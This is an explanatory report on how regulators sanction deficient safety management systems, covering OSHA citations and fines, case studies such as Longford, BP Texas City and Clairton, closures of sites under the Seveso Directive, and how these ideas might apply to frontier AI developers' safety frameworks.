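# Sanctions for deficient safety management systems, from fines to prohibition of operation

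## What it means for a safety management system to be deficient

A safety management system (SMS) is the set of policies, named responsibilities, hazard analyses, controls, checks and corrections that an organisation uses to manage its safety risks. Regulators require one from chemical plants, airlines and other operators whose failures can kill many people at once. They can penalise an operator for a deficient SMS before an accident happens, with penalties ranging from a fine to an order that closes the site. Governments have begun to ask the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) for something similar, a written account of how they manage catastrophic risk. Whether a deficiency could halt an AI company's work, as it can halt a chemical plant's, depends first on what regulators mean by "deficient".

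### What the system consists of

Keeping 1,500 pounds of chlorine on site brings a plant in the United States under a rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. The rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the Code of Federal Regulations, has fourteen elements, and five of them are enough to show how a safety management system (SMS) works.

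The plant must have a team, including someone with experience of the process, analyse what could go wrong, which controls prevent it, and what would happen if those controls failed. It must document how it resolved each of the team's recommendations and update the analysis at least every five years. Before anyone changes equipment, chemicals or procedures, except for like-for-like replacements, the plant must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and who must authorise it. It must train operators, refresh the training at least every three years, and record how it checked that they understood. Within 48 hours, it must begin to investigate any incident, including a near miss, that caused or could reasonably have caused a catastrophic release. Every three years it must certify that it has audited itself to verify that its procedures "are adequate and are being followed".

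These duties depend on one another. The hazard analysis identifies the controls the plant needs, the change procedure keeps that analysis accurate as the plant changes, and investigations and audits reveal failures in either. The rule mostly governs how the operator makes decisions and leaves much of the engineering to the operator. An inspector therefore has to judge how the operator works, which is harder than measuring equipment.

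Other regimes have similar requirements. The European Union's Seveso Directive, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), governs sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. An SMS under the directive must cover seven matters: organisation and personnel, identification of major hazards, operational control, management of change, emergency planning, performance monitoring, and audit and review. Operators of the sites with the largest quantities must also demonstrate, in a safety report to the authorities, that they have put the system into effect, so the burden of proof lies with them. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Management Systems* (2024) requires each airline certified by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to have an SMS made up of safety policy, risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion.

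### Missing, not followed, not working

A deficiency finding is a conclusion by an official or licensed assessor that a required part of an SMS is missing, not followed or not working. At the chlorine plant, a required part would be missing if there were no written procedure for managing changes. The procedure would exist but not be followed if the maintenance crew replaced a pump with a different model and nobody filled in the form. It would be followed but not working if the engineers completed the form for every change and the reviews still overlooked obvious hazards because the reviewers did not understand the chemistry.

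An assessor needs different evidence for each kind of deficiency. A review of documents will usually reveal a missing element. To show that staff ignore a procedure, the assessor needs records and interviews. To show that a procedure does not work, the assessor has to argue that competent people would have done better, and the operator's own experts may well disagree.

Aviation regulators apply this difference in their evaluation methods. The Safety Management International Collaboration Group (SM ICG), whose members include the FAA and its European counterpart, published the *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool* (2019), which grades each part of an SMS on four points. A part is "present" if the company has documented it, "suitable" if it fits the company's size and risks, "operating" if people use it and it produces an output, and "effective" if it achieves the desired outcome.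 Every part must be present and suitable before the company receives its approval. Once the system is in use, an inspector should issue a finding for any process that is not operating. If a process is operating but not effective, however, the inspector should issue no finding and at most suggest improvements. This is probably partly because inspectors' judgements may be subjective, as SM ICG acknowledges.

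Regulators differ on whether a safety management system (SMS) must be effective to comply. *2024 SMS Workshop* (Bosso, Grama and Boersma, 2024) says that, to comply by March 2025, companies that design aircraft in Europe needed every element documented and suitable, but only a minimum set in operation. Slides from the UK CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, include the opposite reading, that an SMS must be effective to comply. The US rules for truck and bus companies, *Safety Fitness Procedures* in the Code of Federal Regulations, likewise require controls that "function effectively". So a procedure that everyone follows but that does not work may be a violation in one industry and only a matter for discussion in another.

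### Deficiency, dangerous condition, accident

A deficient SMS is a problem with an organisation, while a dangerous condition is a problem with the plant at a given moment, such as a blocked relief valve or a vessel close to bursting. An accident is the harm itself. The three can be far apart in time, as the explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, on 25 September 1998 shows.

Bob Weiss, an engineer who worked on the official inquiry, reconstructed the day in the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018). At 08:30 hot oil stopped circulating through part of the plant, which the operators regarded purely as a production problem. By 09:30, according to later simulations, a heat exchanger in a section that normally ran at about 100 °C had cooled to −48 °C, and its steel had become brittle. Nobody on site recognised the danger. At 12:25, after staff had tried to restore the flow of hot oil,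 the exchanger burst. Two men died, eight were injured and Melbourne lost its gas supply for two weeks.

The dangerous condition lasted about three hours, but the management failures behind it were much older. Kenney, Boult and Pitblado, whose firm advised the Royal Commission that investigated the explosion, described Esso's SMS in the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2001) as widely regarded in the field as world-class. Yet the operating manual contained no procedure for a loss of oil flow and no safe temperatures for the exchanger. The training had not taught anyone the hazard, and people with more than 200 years of combined experience at Longford stood near the leaking, ice-covered equipment. A 1994 risk assessment had found that the plant could not isolate its own stores of fuel in an emergency, but apparently nobody acted on it. Weiss adds that an earlier version of the operating instructions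 had included the simple step that would have prevented the accident, but that the step disappeared when the company standardised its procedures.

The training at Longford did not work, and the company did not follow through on its risk assessment. The fault in the manual is harder to classify, because the same gap can count as a missing element or as one that was not followed, depending on which document the assessor starts from. An inspector who read the manual would have reported a missing procedure, but Esso's safety management system had guidelines for such manuals, and the Commission treated the gap as a failure to implement them.

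### Why act on a management failure alone

No inspector could have intervened at Longford in those three hours, because nobody on site knew there was anything to report. A regulator with power to act only on dangerous conditions would have had no grounds to act until that morning, whereas anyone who read the manual before then could have seen the gaps in it.

A good record is also weak evidence of safety when accidents are rare. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) warned that time without a process accident does not necessarily show that all is well, and can breed complacency. According to Izundu's report of the panel's findings, BP had mistakenly taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that it had the risks of fires and explosions under control.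 The panel's mandate did not include root causes, but *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, from the federal accident investigator (CSB), gives organisational failings as the cause of the disaster.

The European Commission analysed 130 major accidents that had occurred since 1982 and judged that existing knowledge and proper management and operating procedures could have prevented 95 per cent of them, according to the Institute for European Environmental Policy's *Manual of European Environmental Policy* (2012). The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judgement was made in hindsight and covers only sites that had accidents. To work out how much danger a deficiency finding indicates, a regulator would need to know how many badly managed sites ran for decades without an accident.

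Assessors also miss problems. An external team assessed Longford's SMS in March and April 1998, six months before the explosion, and Kenney and colleagues list missed opportunities in audit and review among the main lessons of the case. A deficiency finding is therefore a reason to expect trouble, but not a reliable predictor of it, which helps to explain why the law tends to reserve closure for grave cases. The Seveso Directive, for example, obliges authorities to prohibit operation where an operator's preventive measures are "seriously deficient".

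### The ladder of sanctions

If the chlorine plant has skipped its change reviews, an inspector may begin with advice. The next step is to require corrective action, in this case a review of the skipped changes by a set date. If the plant misses the deadline, the authority may fine it. After that, the authority can impose a partial restriction, forbidding the plant to run the unit with the unreviewed changes. A stop order, meaning any binding instruction to cease all or part of an operation, can then extend to the whole site. The final step is to withdraw permission to operate permanently. Few regulators have all of these powers.

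The best-known theory of how to use escalating sanctions is responsive regulation, which Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) drew as a pyramid in *Responsive Regulation*. Persuasion forms the broad base and makes up most of the regulator's work. The levels above it are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal prosecution, temporary shutdown or suspension of a licence, and finally revocation. The regulator cooperates until the firm cheats, then escalates, and relents once the firm complies. They took this "tit for tat" rule partly from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz had modelled enforcement as a repeated game between a firm that wants low costs and a regulator that wants compliance, and found that the rule would probably lead both to cooperate.

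The most severe sanctions matter even when the regulator hardly ever uses them. Rational firms will often delay complying, because this postpones the cost and may win concessions. If the penalty grows with each refusal, they no longer gain by delaying. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who helped to run wartime price controls in the United States: 20 per cent of firms would comply with any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would comply if the threat to the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. These figures are an administrator's impression rather than a measurement.

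A regulator that can impose only the most severe sanction is in a weak position. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of an authority whose only sanction is to take a television station off the air. This is so drastic that the authority cannot use it for ordinary offences, and the stations know this. Intermediate sanctions make the threat believable. Regulators that punish first also learn less, because staff tell friendly inspectors about problems they would hide from a policeman. That matters a great deal for an SMS, because much of the evidence comes from the operator's own records and employees.

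The pyramid is a heuristic, as Regulatory Frontlines noted in *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), and its empirical support is hard to judge from outside. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite lists later studies as evidence that the approach is effective, but Braithwaite originated the theory and chose the studies. Braithwaite has also narrowed the theory. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* draws on research showing that nonviolent resistance to regimes succeeds twice as often as armed struggle, and concludes that harsher sanctions at the top of the pyramid do not always make the milder measures at its base more effective. Those limits concern violence, so they largely don't apply to plant closures. A more practical worry for hazardous industries is that a regulator who escalates one step at a time may still be sending letters when a serious accident happens.

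### Legal routes to a stop

Authorities can stop an operation in several ways, and the choice largely determines who has to prove what, and when. They can issue a direct order, which the operator can contest only after stopping. Where the law requires a certificate to operate, they can suspend or revoke it, as the FAA can do to ground an airline. A regulator can also seek a court injunction, but it must first persuade a judge, which protects the operator and delays the shutdown.

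The remaining route is a safety rating with automatic consequences. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a US truck or bus company that receives notice of a proposed "unsatisfactory" rating must stop operating on the 46th day if it carries passengers or placarded hazardous materials, and on the 61st day otherwise, unless it first improves or gets the rating changed. The rating depends on the company's safety management controls. If they are inadequate in a way that could lead to violations or accidents, the company is rated "conditional" and may continue operating. It is rated "unsatisfactory" only if they have already done so. The listed occurrences include unqualified drivers and missing accident records, so a company can be rated "unsatisfactory" without having had a crash.

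### The same terms applied to AI

Developers produce the behaviour of a modern AI model by training it, rather than by writing it line by line. During training, large numbers of specialised chips adjust billions of numerical values inside the model until its outputs fit the examples and goals the developer has chosen. For the most capable models, this can take months. Internal use is the developer's own use of the model, for instance to write software or run experiments, before or without any release to customers. Deployment means making the model available to people outside the company. An authority could in principle stop any one of these without stopping the others. For example, a company barred from deploying a model would still have it on its servers, and its staff could still use it.

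A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Its nearest equivalent to the chlorine plant's SMS is its frontier AI framework, the written protocols it uses to assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. The framework might list dangerous abilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, and specify how to test for them, which safeguards a positive result requires, and who decides.

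The same three kinds of finding apply to AI developers. If a law requires a framework to cover internal use and a company's framework covers only release to customers, an element is missing. If the company promises tests before every release but skips them under deadline pressure, it is not following its framework. If it runs every test and the tests miss an ability that the model has, the framework is not working. This third finding will be the hardest for an outsider to establish. OSHA's inspectors can compare a plant's equipment with what the chemical rule calls "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". AI developers have had only a few years to develop such practices, so an assessor who judges their tests inadequate has much less established practice to cite.

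## OSHA citations and fines for process safety failures

When OSHA finds that a plant's safety management is deficient, it issues a citation, which is a written charge that the employer has violated a safety standard. The citation proposes a penalty and sets a deadline for correcting the violation (abatement). OSHA cannot itself order the plant to stop operating, so a citation's effect depends on the size of the penalty, how long the employer can delay paying it, and how likely the employer thinks an inspection is.

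### From inspection to citation

OSHA can cite a plant before anyone gets hurt. On 30 June 2010 it began inspecting a refinery in Pasadena, Texas, under a national programme that checks refineries against the process safety rule. It cited the company for 21 serious violations and proposed $115,650 in penalties, about $5,500 each, according to Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Texas Refinery for Multiple Safety Hazards* (2011). The violations included unsupported piping, valves with nothing to prevent them from closing, and failure to carry out annual audits of confined spaces.

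OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, the agency's handbook for its staff, requires inspectors to document that a violation exposed employees to a hazard, normally within the six months before the citation. A gap in the paperwork is not enough on its own. An inspector who found a seven-year-old hazard analysis at the chlorine plant would have to show that people worked near the process it covered, which is easy at a running plant. OSHA must also prove that the employer knew of the violation or could have discovered it with reasonable diligence. The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), according to the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act*.

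The agency then classifies the violation. It is serious if an accident resulting from it could well kill or badly injure someone. The likelihood of the accident affects only the penalty, not the classification, so a violation that might cause an explosion once in a thousand years still counts as serious. A violation is willful if the employer intentionally disregarded the law or was plainly indifferent to employees' safety, and repeated if OSHA has already cited the employer for much the same thing. The maximum penalty for a willful or repeated violation is ten times that for a serious one, so what the managers knew can greatly affect the fine.

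### Working out a penalty

In 2026 OSHA can propose penalties of up to $16,550 for a serious violation, $165,514 for a willful or repeated one, and $16,550 a day for failure to abate. These maximums are unchanged from 2025. The law ties the annual increase to the October consumer price index, which was not produced because of a government shutdown (OSHA, 2026).

Few employers face the maximum for a serious violation. Suppose the chlorine plant belongs to a company with 80 employees, OSHA has never inspected it, and 12 of its operators are overdue for refresher training. The inspector would normally combine the 12 lapses into one serious violation. The severity is high because chlorine can kill. If the operators are experienced and the plant has had no releases, the inspector might put the probability of harm in the lower of two categories. High severity and lesser probability give a starting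 penalty of $11,823. OSHA then applies the reductions in the penalty chapter of its *Field Operations Manual* one at a time, each to the amount left after the previous one.

| Step | With a deficient SMS | With a written and effective SMS |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | $11,823 | $11,823 |
| Size: 30% off for 26 to 100 employees | $8,276 | $8,276 |
| Good faith: up to 25% off | $8,276 (no reduction) | $6,207 |
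| History: 20% off if never inspected | $6,621 | $4,966 |
| Quick correction: 15% off | $5,628 | $4,221 |

In this calculation, only the good-faith reduction depends on the SMS as a whole. An employer whose SMS is missing or has major deficiencies loses the reduction, which in this example raises the penalty by about $1,400.

Fines for willful violations are much higher. If the managers knew the training was overdue and chose to skip it, OSHA could start from $165,514. The reduction for company size is smaller for willful violations (20 per cent for a company of 80 people). After that and the history reduction, the penalty would be about $105,900. The area director, who heads the local OSHA office, can also refuse the reductions, for instance when the violation relates to a death.

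OSHA can multiply the total penalty by charging each instance of a violation separately. Failing to train twelve operators would then bring fines of about $67,500 if the violations were classed as serious, or $1.27 million if willful. The agency adopted this method in 1986 and set out the criteria in a 1990 directive, which Hawaii's safety agency (HIOSH) reproduced in its *Guideline on Handling of Cases to be Proposed for Violation-By-Violation Penalties* (1994). The stated purpose was to extend the effect of a small inspectorate, since a very large penalty also influences employers OSHA has not inspected. The directive covered only conduct "worse than just willful", as the Washington Legal Foundation (2023) put it, meaning willful violations with a further aggravating feature such as deaths or an extensive record of earlier violations.

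OSHA's *Instance-by-Instance Citation Policy for Serious, Repeat, and Other-Than-Serious Violations* (2024) extended instance-by-instance citation, in which each instance of a violation can carry its own penalty, to ordinary serious violations where it is necessary for deterrence and the case has an aggravating feature. Legally, the wording of the standard must allow separate citations, and a single correction must not be able to cure every instance. OSHA can cite training failures this way because its rules create a separate duty towards each employee. It probably can't do the same for a missing hazard analysis for one process, because one analysis would cure the violation, however many people it endangers. OSHA can therefore multiply penalties more easily for untrained people and untested valves than for the management decisions that caused those failures.

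### Settlement, contest and delay

The employer has 15 working days to comply, ask for an informal conference with OSHA, or contest the citation before the independent Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission. According to Open Casebook's *OSHA Enforcement*, 90 per cent of cases end in a negotiated settlement with a lower fine. For OSHA, a settlement starts the correction sooner and can include measures that no standard requires, such as an outside audit.

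In a contested case, an administrative law judge holds a hearing and issues a decision. Any member of the commission can order a review of the decision within 30 days. If none does, the decision becomes final, and the losing side has 60 days to appeal to a federal court of appeals, according to the National Law Review. Until the case ends, the employer does not have to pay the fine or make the safety changes, according to Investigate Midwest's *Federal worker-safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025).

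A contested citation can take a long time to resolve. The commission has three seats and needs two members for a quorum, but it had no members for more than five months from the beginning of May 2025. OSHRC's *Commission Monthly Case Activity for June 2026* (2026) lists 36 pending cases at the start of the month and the same 36 at the end. The judges continue to hear new cases, so the delay mainly affects those that had already reached the commission. For an employer facing an expensive correction, the delay from a contest can be worth more than any reduction in the fine.

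Once a citation is final and the deadline for correcting the violation has passed, OSHA can return and cite the employer for failure to abate. The penalty accrues daily, normally for up to 30 days, which at 2026 rates limits it to $496,500 for each uncorrected violation.

### Why OSHA cannot close a plant

An OSHA inspector can warn workers of an imminent danger and urge the employer to stop work, but only a court can compel the employer to stop. Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, allows a federal district court to halt a practice or condition that can reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone immediately, or before the ordinary process of citation and abatement could remove the danger.

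A vessel close to bursting would meet the Section 13 test, but an overdue hazard analysis would not, because the ordinary process can deal with it in time. Section 13 covers dangerous conditions and leaves deficient management to fines, whereas European authorities must prohibit operation when a site's preventive measures are seriously deficient. Such a power would not have helped at Longford, where nobody recognised the danger.

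Congress gave mine inspectors much stronger powers. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, an inspector who finds an imminent danger immediately orders everyone out of the affected area except those needed to remove the danger. Inspectors can also order miners out when the operator misses the deadline for correcting a violation, even if the danger is not imminent. The power to act on a pattern of violations comes closest to punishing bad management. Once the Mine Safety and Health Administration has notified an operator of a pattern of significant violations, any further significant violation found within 90 days leads to an order to withdraw miners. The operator remains subject to such orders until an inspection of the entire mine finds no significant violations.

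Under a withdrawal order, miners leave the area first and the operator contests the order afterwards. While the dispute is pending, the operator generally has to correct the problem or keep the area closed, whereas a chemical company that disputes an OSHA citation can carry on as before. Delays in review therefore hurt the mine operator but help the chemical company. Bloomberg Law's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026) reported in May that the separate commission for mine cases would lose its quorum in August.

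Even so, closing one area at a time may not change how a company runs a mine. The Mine Safety and Health Administration reported that in 2009 it issued 48 withdrawal orders at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia for violations the operator knew or should have known about. An explosion there killed 29 miners on 5 April 2010. An error in the agency's computer screening had kept the mine off its list of candidates for a pattern-of-violations notice.

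### BP Texas City

OSHA's *BP History Fact Sheet* reports that BP agreed in September 2005 to pay $21 million over the Texas City explosion of that March, then the largest penalty in the agency's history. BP also agreed to have an independent auditor evaluate its process safety management, to carry out all the auditor's feasible recommendations, and to check whether individual pieces of equipment had adequate pressure relief. It had until 22 September 2009 to meet these commitments.

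Four more people died at the refinery in those four years. A lift crushed one against a pipe rack, another was electrocuted while working on a lighting circuit, a third died when the head blew off a pressure vessel, and a front-end loader struck and pinned the fourth. OSHA inspected the site 17 times. In June 2006 the auditor recommended that BP adopt an industry standard for safety instrumented systems, the automatic controls that bring a process to a safe state when it goes outside its limits.

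OSHA started a six-month inspection in May 2009 to see whether BP had kept the agreement, and in October it proposed penalties of $87.43 million. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *US Department of Labors OSHA issues record-breaking fines to BP*, $56.7 million of this was for 270 notices of failure to abate, each penalized for 30 days at the daily maximum of the time, $7,000. The other $30.73 million was for 439 new willful violations, mostly concerning pressure relief, at the maximum of $70,000 each. Of the 270 notices, 242 concerned the standard for safety instrumented systems and 28 concerned studies of relief devices, according to PropertyCasualty360's *More Pain at the Pump* (2009).

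BP contested the penalties at once. It said it had complied with the agreement, according to the ABA Journal's *OSHA Hits BP Refinery With Monster $87.4M Fine*, and the refinery's manager described its safety work as among the most strenuous the industry had seen. Government lawyers then found that OSHA had entered 29 of the notices twice, which reduced the failure-to-abate penalty to $50.6 million. In August 2010 BP agreed to pay that amount in full and to spend at least $500 million on safety at the refinery, as the U.S. Department of Labor announced in *BP to pay $50.6 million to resolve US Labor Department litigation* (2010).

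Most of the willful citations were not settled until 2012, when BP agreed to pay $13,027,000 to resolve 409 of the 439, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *BP agrees to pay more than $13 million and abate violations*. That is about $31,900 per citation, less than half of what OSHA had proposed.

BP paid roughly $85 million in fines in all, and in 2010 it promised to spend about ten times that year's fine on safety, so the threat of daily penalties did eventually lead to a large financial commitment. But BP had known for four years that OSHA would return to check, and by the agency's account it still left hundreds of hazards in place. It may have judged that the work would cost more than the fines, disagreed in good faith about what the settlement required, or failed to manage a very large repair programme. A larger fine would help most in the first case. The refinery could process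 475,000 barrels of crude a day. If it earned $5 on each barrel, a figure assumed only for illustration, it would have made back the $50.6 million fine in about three weeks. A month-long shutdown order would therefore have cost it more than that fine, the largest OSHA had ever collected.

### The Clairton explosion

OSHA's penalty can be small when the agency neither alleges willfulness nor cites each instance separately, as a recent case shows. On 11 August 2025, workers at U.S. Steel's coke plant in Clairton, near Pittsburgh, used pressurised water to clean a gas valve. A company executive later told residents that the workers had trapped water at 3,000 pounds per square inch in a valve designed for 50, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Flags Safety Issues That ‘Exposed’ Workers to Explosion at US Steel* (2026). The valve broke, and about 19 pounds of coke oven gas escaped and exploded.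 The explosion killed two employees, injured 11 other people and caused an estimated $52.5 million in damage. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Coke Oven Gas Explosion at U.S. Steel Clairton Coke Works* (2026) found that workers had been cleaning valves this way for at least three years without a written procedure.

OSHA issued its citations on 9 February 2026, two days before the six-month deadline. Five of the items fell under the process safety rule. U.S. Steel had not recorded the maximum amount of gas the process could hold, updated the hazard analysis within five years, or trained the workers to wash the valve safely. It also had no safe method for controlling the gas during the cleaning and no written procedures for maintaining the valve. An inspector could have found at least the overdue analysis and the missing procedures before the explosion. None of the items the board lists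 concerns the placement of occupied buildings less than 20 feet above the gas pipes, which in the board's view led to both deaths. Site management had earlier rejected a recommendation to study that risk.

OSHA proposed a penalty of $118,214 for seven serious violations and one lesser one, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *US Department of Labor cites 2 Pennsylvania employers with serious safety violations* (2026). The maximum for seven serious violations is $115,850, so OSHA must have proposed close to the maximum for each one. The total was still about 0.2 per cent of the damage.

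U.S. Steel has contested the citations, and the case was still open in August 2026. The outcome may depend on whether the process safety rule applied to the gas. The company had relied on a 2010 calculation that left out part of the process, and it did not know that OSHA had changed its interpretation of an exemption for fuels in 2013. The board thinks the rule appears to apply.

Tennessee, which enforces workplace safety through its own agency, proposed a much larger penalty after an explosion at a munitions plant killed 16 people in October 2025. TOSHA's *Statement Regarding Tennessee OSHA’s Investigation into Accurate Energy Systems* (2026) lists penalties totaling $3,133,900, including $3 million for 59 willful violations and $93,300 for 32 serious violations. Under the state's formula, the number of deaths does not affect the penalty.

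### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker gave the theory of deterrence its standard form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Applied to a company that cares only about money, it says that a fine deters a violation if

p × F > g

where p is the probability that the regulator detects and punishes the violation, F is the penalty, and g is what the company gains by not complying. The condition applies to fines on AI developers as much as to those on refineries.

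Suppose that a refinery can save $1 million by skipping a study of its relief valves, and has a one in ten chance of an inspection that would reveal this. At the 2026 maximum, the expected penalty is $1,655 for one serious violation and $16,551 for one willful violation. The fine would have to exceed $10 million to deter the company, which would take 61 willful violations at the maximum. Even if OSHA has already cited the refinery and is certain to return, the penalty for failing to abate a single violation for 30 days is less than the cost of the study. OSHA could make compliance the cheaper choice only by charging many instances, as at Texas City.

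Settlements and long contests further reduce the penalty (F), and the probability of incurring it (p) has recently fallen. OSHA carried out 23,531 inspections between April and September 2025, 20 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2024, and issued 42 per cent fewer willful citations. *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement* (Deffebach, Kapoor and Keller, 2026) summarises these internal OSHA figures for employers, taking them from a letter by six Democratic senators. Penalties would have to rise by 25 per cent to offset a 20 per cent fall in p, but the maximum penalties have not risen.

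The condition leaves out the company's own losses in an accident. The damage to U.S. Steel's plant was more than 400 times the proposed fine, and the prospect of such losses should have been a far stronger reason to write a procedure than anything OSHA could threaten. A company that overlooks a risk of that size is probably not weighing it correctly. A somewhat larger fine may not get its attention either, but an inspector who points out the hazard might.

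### What inspections and publicity achieve

The evidence suggests that routine inspections with small fines change more than they would if companies followed this arithmetic. California's safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection, which allowed a fair comparison with those it did not select. Levine, Toffel and Johnson, in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), matched 409 inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not selected. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the comparison group and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent, with no sign of harm to employment, sales or the firms' survival.

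In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), the same researchers studied a federal programme that had also assigned some inspections at random. They estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 per cent. Two randomised programmes with nearly the same result are strong evidence that inspections reduce ordinary injuries, but they don't show how much of the effect comes from the fines and how much from the inspector's visit itself.

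Using records from Pennsylvania, Haviland and colleagues found in *A New Estimate of the Impact of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injury Rates* (2012) that inspections with penalties reduced injuries by 19 to 24 per cent a year over the next two years, while inspections without penalties had no detectable effect. This suggests that even small fines matter. The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial, though, because inspectors penalise the workplaces where they find the most wrong, and those may have had the most room to improve. The effect also appeared only at workplaces with 20 to 250 employees, so it may not apply to sites as large as Texas City, which had about 1,200, or Clairton, which had about 1,150.

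Publicity about a penalty seems to affect far more workplaces than a single inspection does. From 2009, OSHA's regional offices issued a press release whenever the penalties at a workplace exceeded a threshold, usually $40,000. Workplaces just above and just below the threshold had committed similar violations, but only those above it made the news. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson used this difference to measure how the publicity affected neighbouring workplaces. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73 per cent fewer violations in later inspections. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement. Publicity about a $40,000 penalty therefore prevented more violations than the expected fine (p × F) could have. Employers may have feared the same exposure, or the news may simply have reminded them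 that OSHA was active nearby.

### Ordinary injuries and rare disasters

These studies all count ordinary injuries or violations, which are a poor guide to the risk of a major accident. BP's injury rate, for example, was falling before the Texas City explosion. Managers can usually see and quickly remove the cause of a fall or a cut hand. The faults that lead to explosions often lie in an old hazard analysis or an untested relief system, and correcting them can take years and cost millions. An inspection could therefore reduce injuries at a refinery by 9 per cent without changing the risk of an explosion.

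Researchers could not easily run the same kind of trial for disasters. If one plant in a thousand had a major accident each year and inspections reduced that rate by 10 per cent, researchers would need about 1,500 accidents in the uninspected group alone, or 1.5 million plant-years, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They could instead count more frequent warning signs, such as small leaks, overdue equipment tests and automatic shutdowns. But they would then have to show that sites that improve on these measures also have fewer explosions, and collecting that evidence would take decades.

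## The duty to close hazardous sites under the Seveso Directive

Unlike OSHA, European authorities can normally stop a plant without going to court. The Seveso Directive requires them to do so if the plant's safety measures are "seriously deficient". The directive does not define this phrase, and most national authorities interpret it case by case. Between 2019 and 2022, authorities in the European Union closed about one in 165 of the sites the directive covers.

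### What Article 19 requires

Under Article 19, *Prohibition of use*, member states "shall prohibit" the use of a site where the operator's measures to prevent and mitigate major accidents are seriously deficient. An authority has discretion in deciding whether a deficiency is serious, but if it decides that it is, it must prohibit use. The duty also applies to bringing a site into use, so an authority can keep a new plant from starting.

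An order can cover a whole site, one installation or storage facility, or any part of these. At the chlorine plant, the authority could stop the unit that fills cylinders and leave the rest running. National authorities often limit their orders in this way. In Germany, prohibitions tend to apply to critical installations or single processes, and Lithuania has prohibited the use of individual pieces of equipment.

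In judging whether the measures are seriously deficient, authorities must take into account any serious failure to carry out the actions identified in an inspection report. Suppose inspectors told the chlorine plant in January that it had until March to review the changes it had made without review, and by June it has reviewed none of them. An authority worried about the plant's management can then point to a written demand and a missed deadline, instead of relying on a general opinion of how the company runs the plant.

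A separate, weaker rule covers late documents. If the operator misses the deadline for a notification, a report or other required information, the authority "may" prohibit operation without showing that the plant is unsafe, but it can also decide to wait. In one case, inspectors stopped a petrochemical site that was operating without an approved safety report, and the operator resumed work once it had the approval.

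The operator can appeal to a body that national law designates. Article 19 leaves each country to decide whether the site must stay closed during the appeal.

### How authorities interpret "seriously deficient"

Hungary's disaster management authority wanted to know whether other countries had a detailed checklist that would help a prohibition survive an appeal. *Survey on Enforcement* (Domján, 2021) reported the answers of 20 respondents from 19 countries. The questions covered operating permits, who can initiate a prohibition, what legal form it takes and which criteria apply. Fifteen respondents had no specific criteria. Only Romania had criteria in its legislation, and only Norway had them in a guidance document, which is not public.

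Norway's criteria include serious deviations in the management system, large organisational or technical changes that affect safety, and deficiencies that the operator has not corrected by the deadline. Slovakia requires either an imminent threat to people, the environment or property, or a failure to remedy serious violations. In Finland the authority sets a deadline after the inspection, then fines the company, and only then prohibits operation.

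A Belgian respondent called the decision to prohibit operation "more strategy-driven than deficiency-driven". Belgium had considered prohibition only for companies that had not improved after tougher supervision, such as frequent inspections and formal declarations from top managers. The respondent could not imagine using it for one specific deficiency. This approach resembles the pyramid of responsive regulation but is hard to reconcile with the word "shall" in Article 19. Its best defence is that Article 19 makes the operator's response to inspections relevant, so a deficiency can become serious because the operator will not correct it. However, the approach can let a company that seems cooperative keep a dangerous site running for a long time.

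Vague criteria also make an authority's decisions harder to defend in court. Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court annulled most of the conditions in one site's modified permit because the authority had not explained them or made clear which criteria it had used. A list of criteria would help, but a good one is difficult to write. The survey collected 22 suggestions. Some were precise, such as a lack of overfill protection on storage tanks, but others, such as the "absence of necessary safety measures", did not specify which measures are necessary.

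### Romania's procedure

Romania adopted its criteria in July 2021. *Seveso prohibition of use in Romania* divides them into three groups. The organisational criteria include failing to submit required documents, failing to analyse risks by the official methods, and having no emergency response service. The technical criteria cover missing or broken fire protection, safety systems, measuring equipment and public alarms. The location criteria concern unsafe distances between the site and homes, public areas or transport routes.

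If the chlorine plant were in Romania and its automatic shut-off valves had stopped working, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. Inspectors record the fault in a statement of findings and an inspection report.
2. The operator can try to show that the fault is temporary and that it has adequate protection in place until the valves work again.
3. If it cannot, the authorities prohibit the use of the installation or the whole site. They have to consider safety, but they must also avoid harming the operator's business without justification.
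4. The operator may carry out repairs while the prohibition is in force. It then sends the authorities a letter with evidence that it has done what they required.
5. The authorities examine the evidence, if necessary by visiting the site, and propose either to lift the prohibition or to continue it.

The operator can go to court at any stage. The restart conditions follow from the inspectors' original findings. If the inspectors record only broken valves, for example, the operator can reopen by repairing them, even if nobody has found out why the maintenance programme did not prevent the failure. To require changes to how the site is managed, inspectors would have to include the management failure in their findings.

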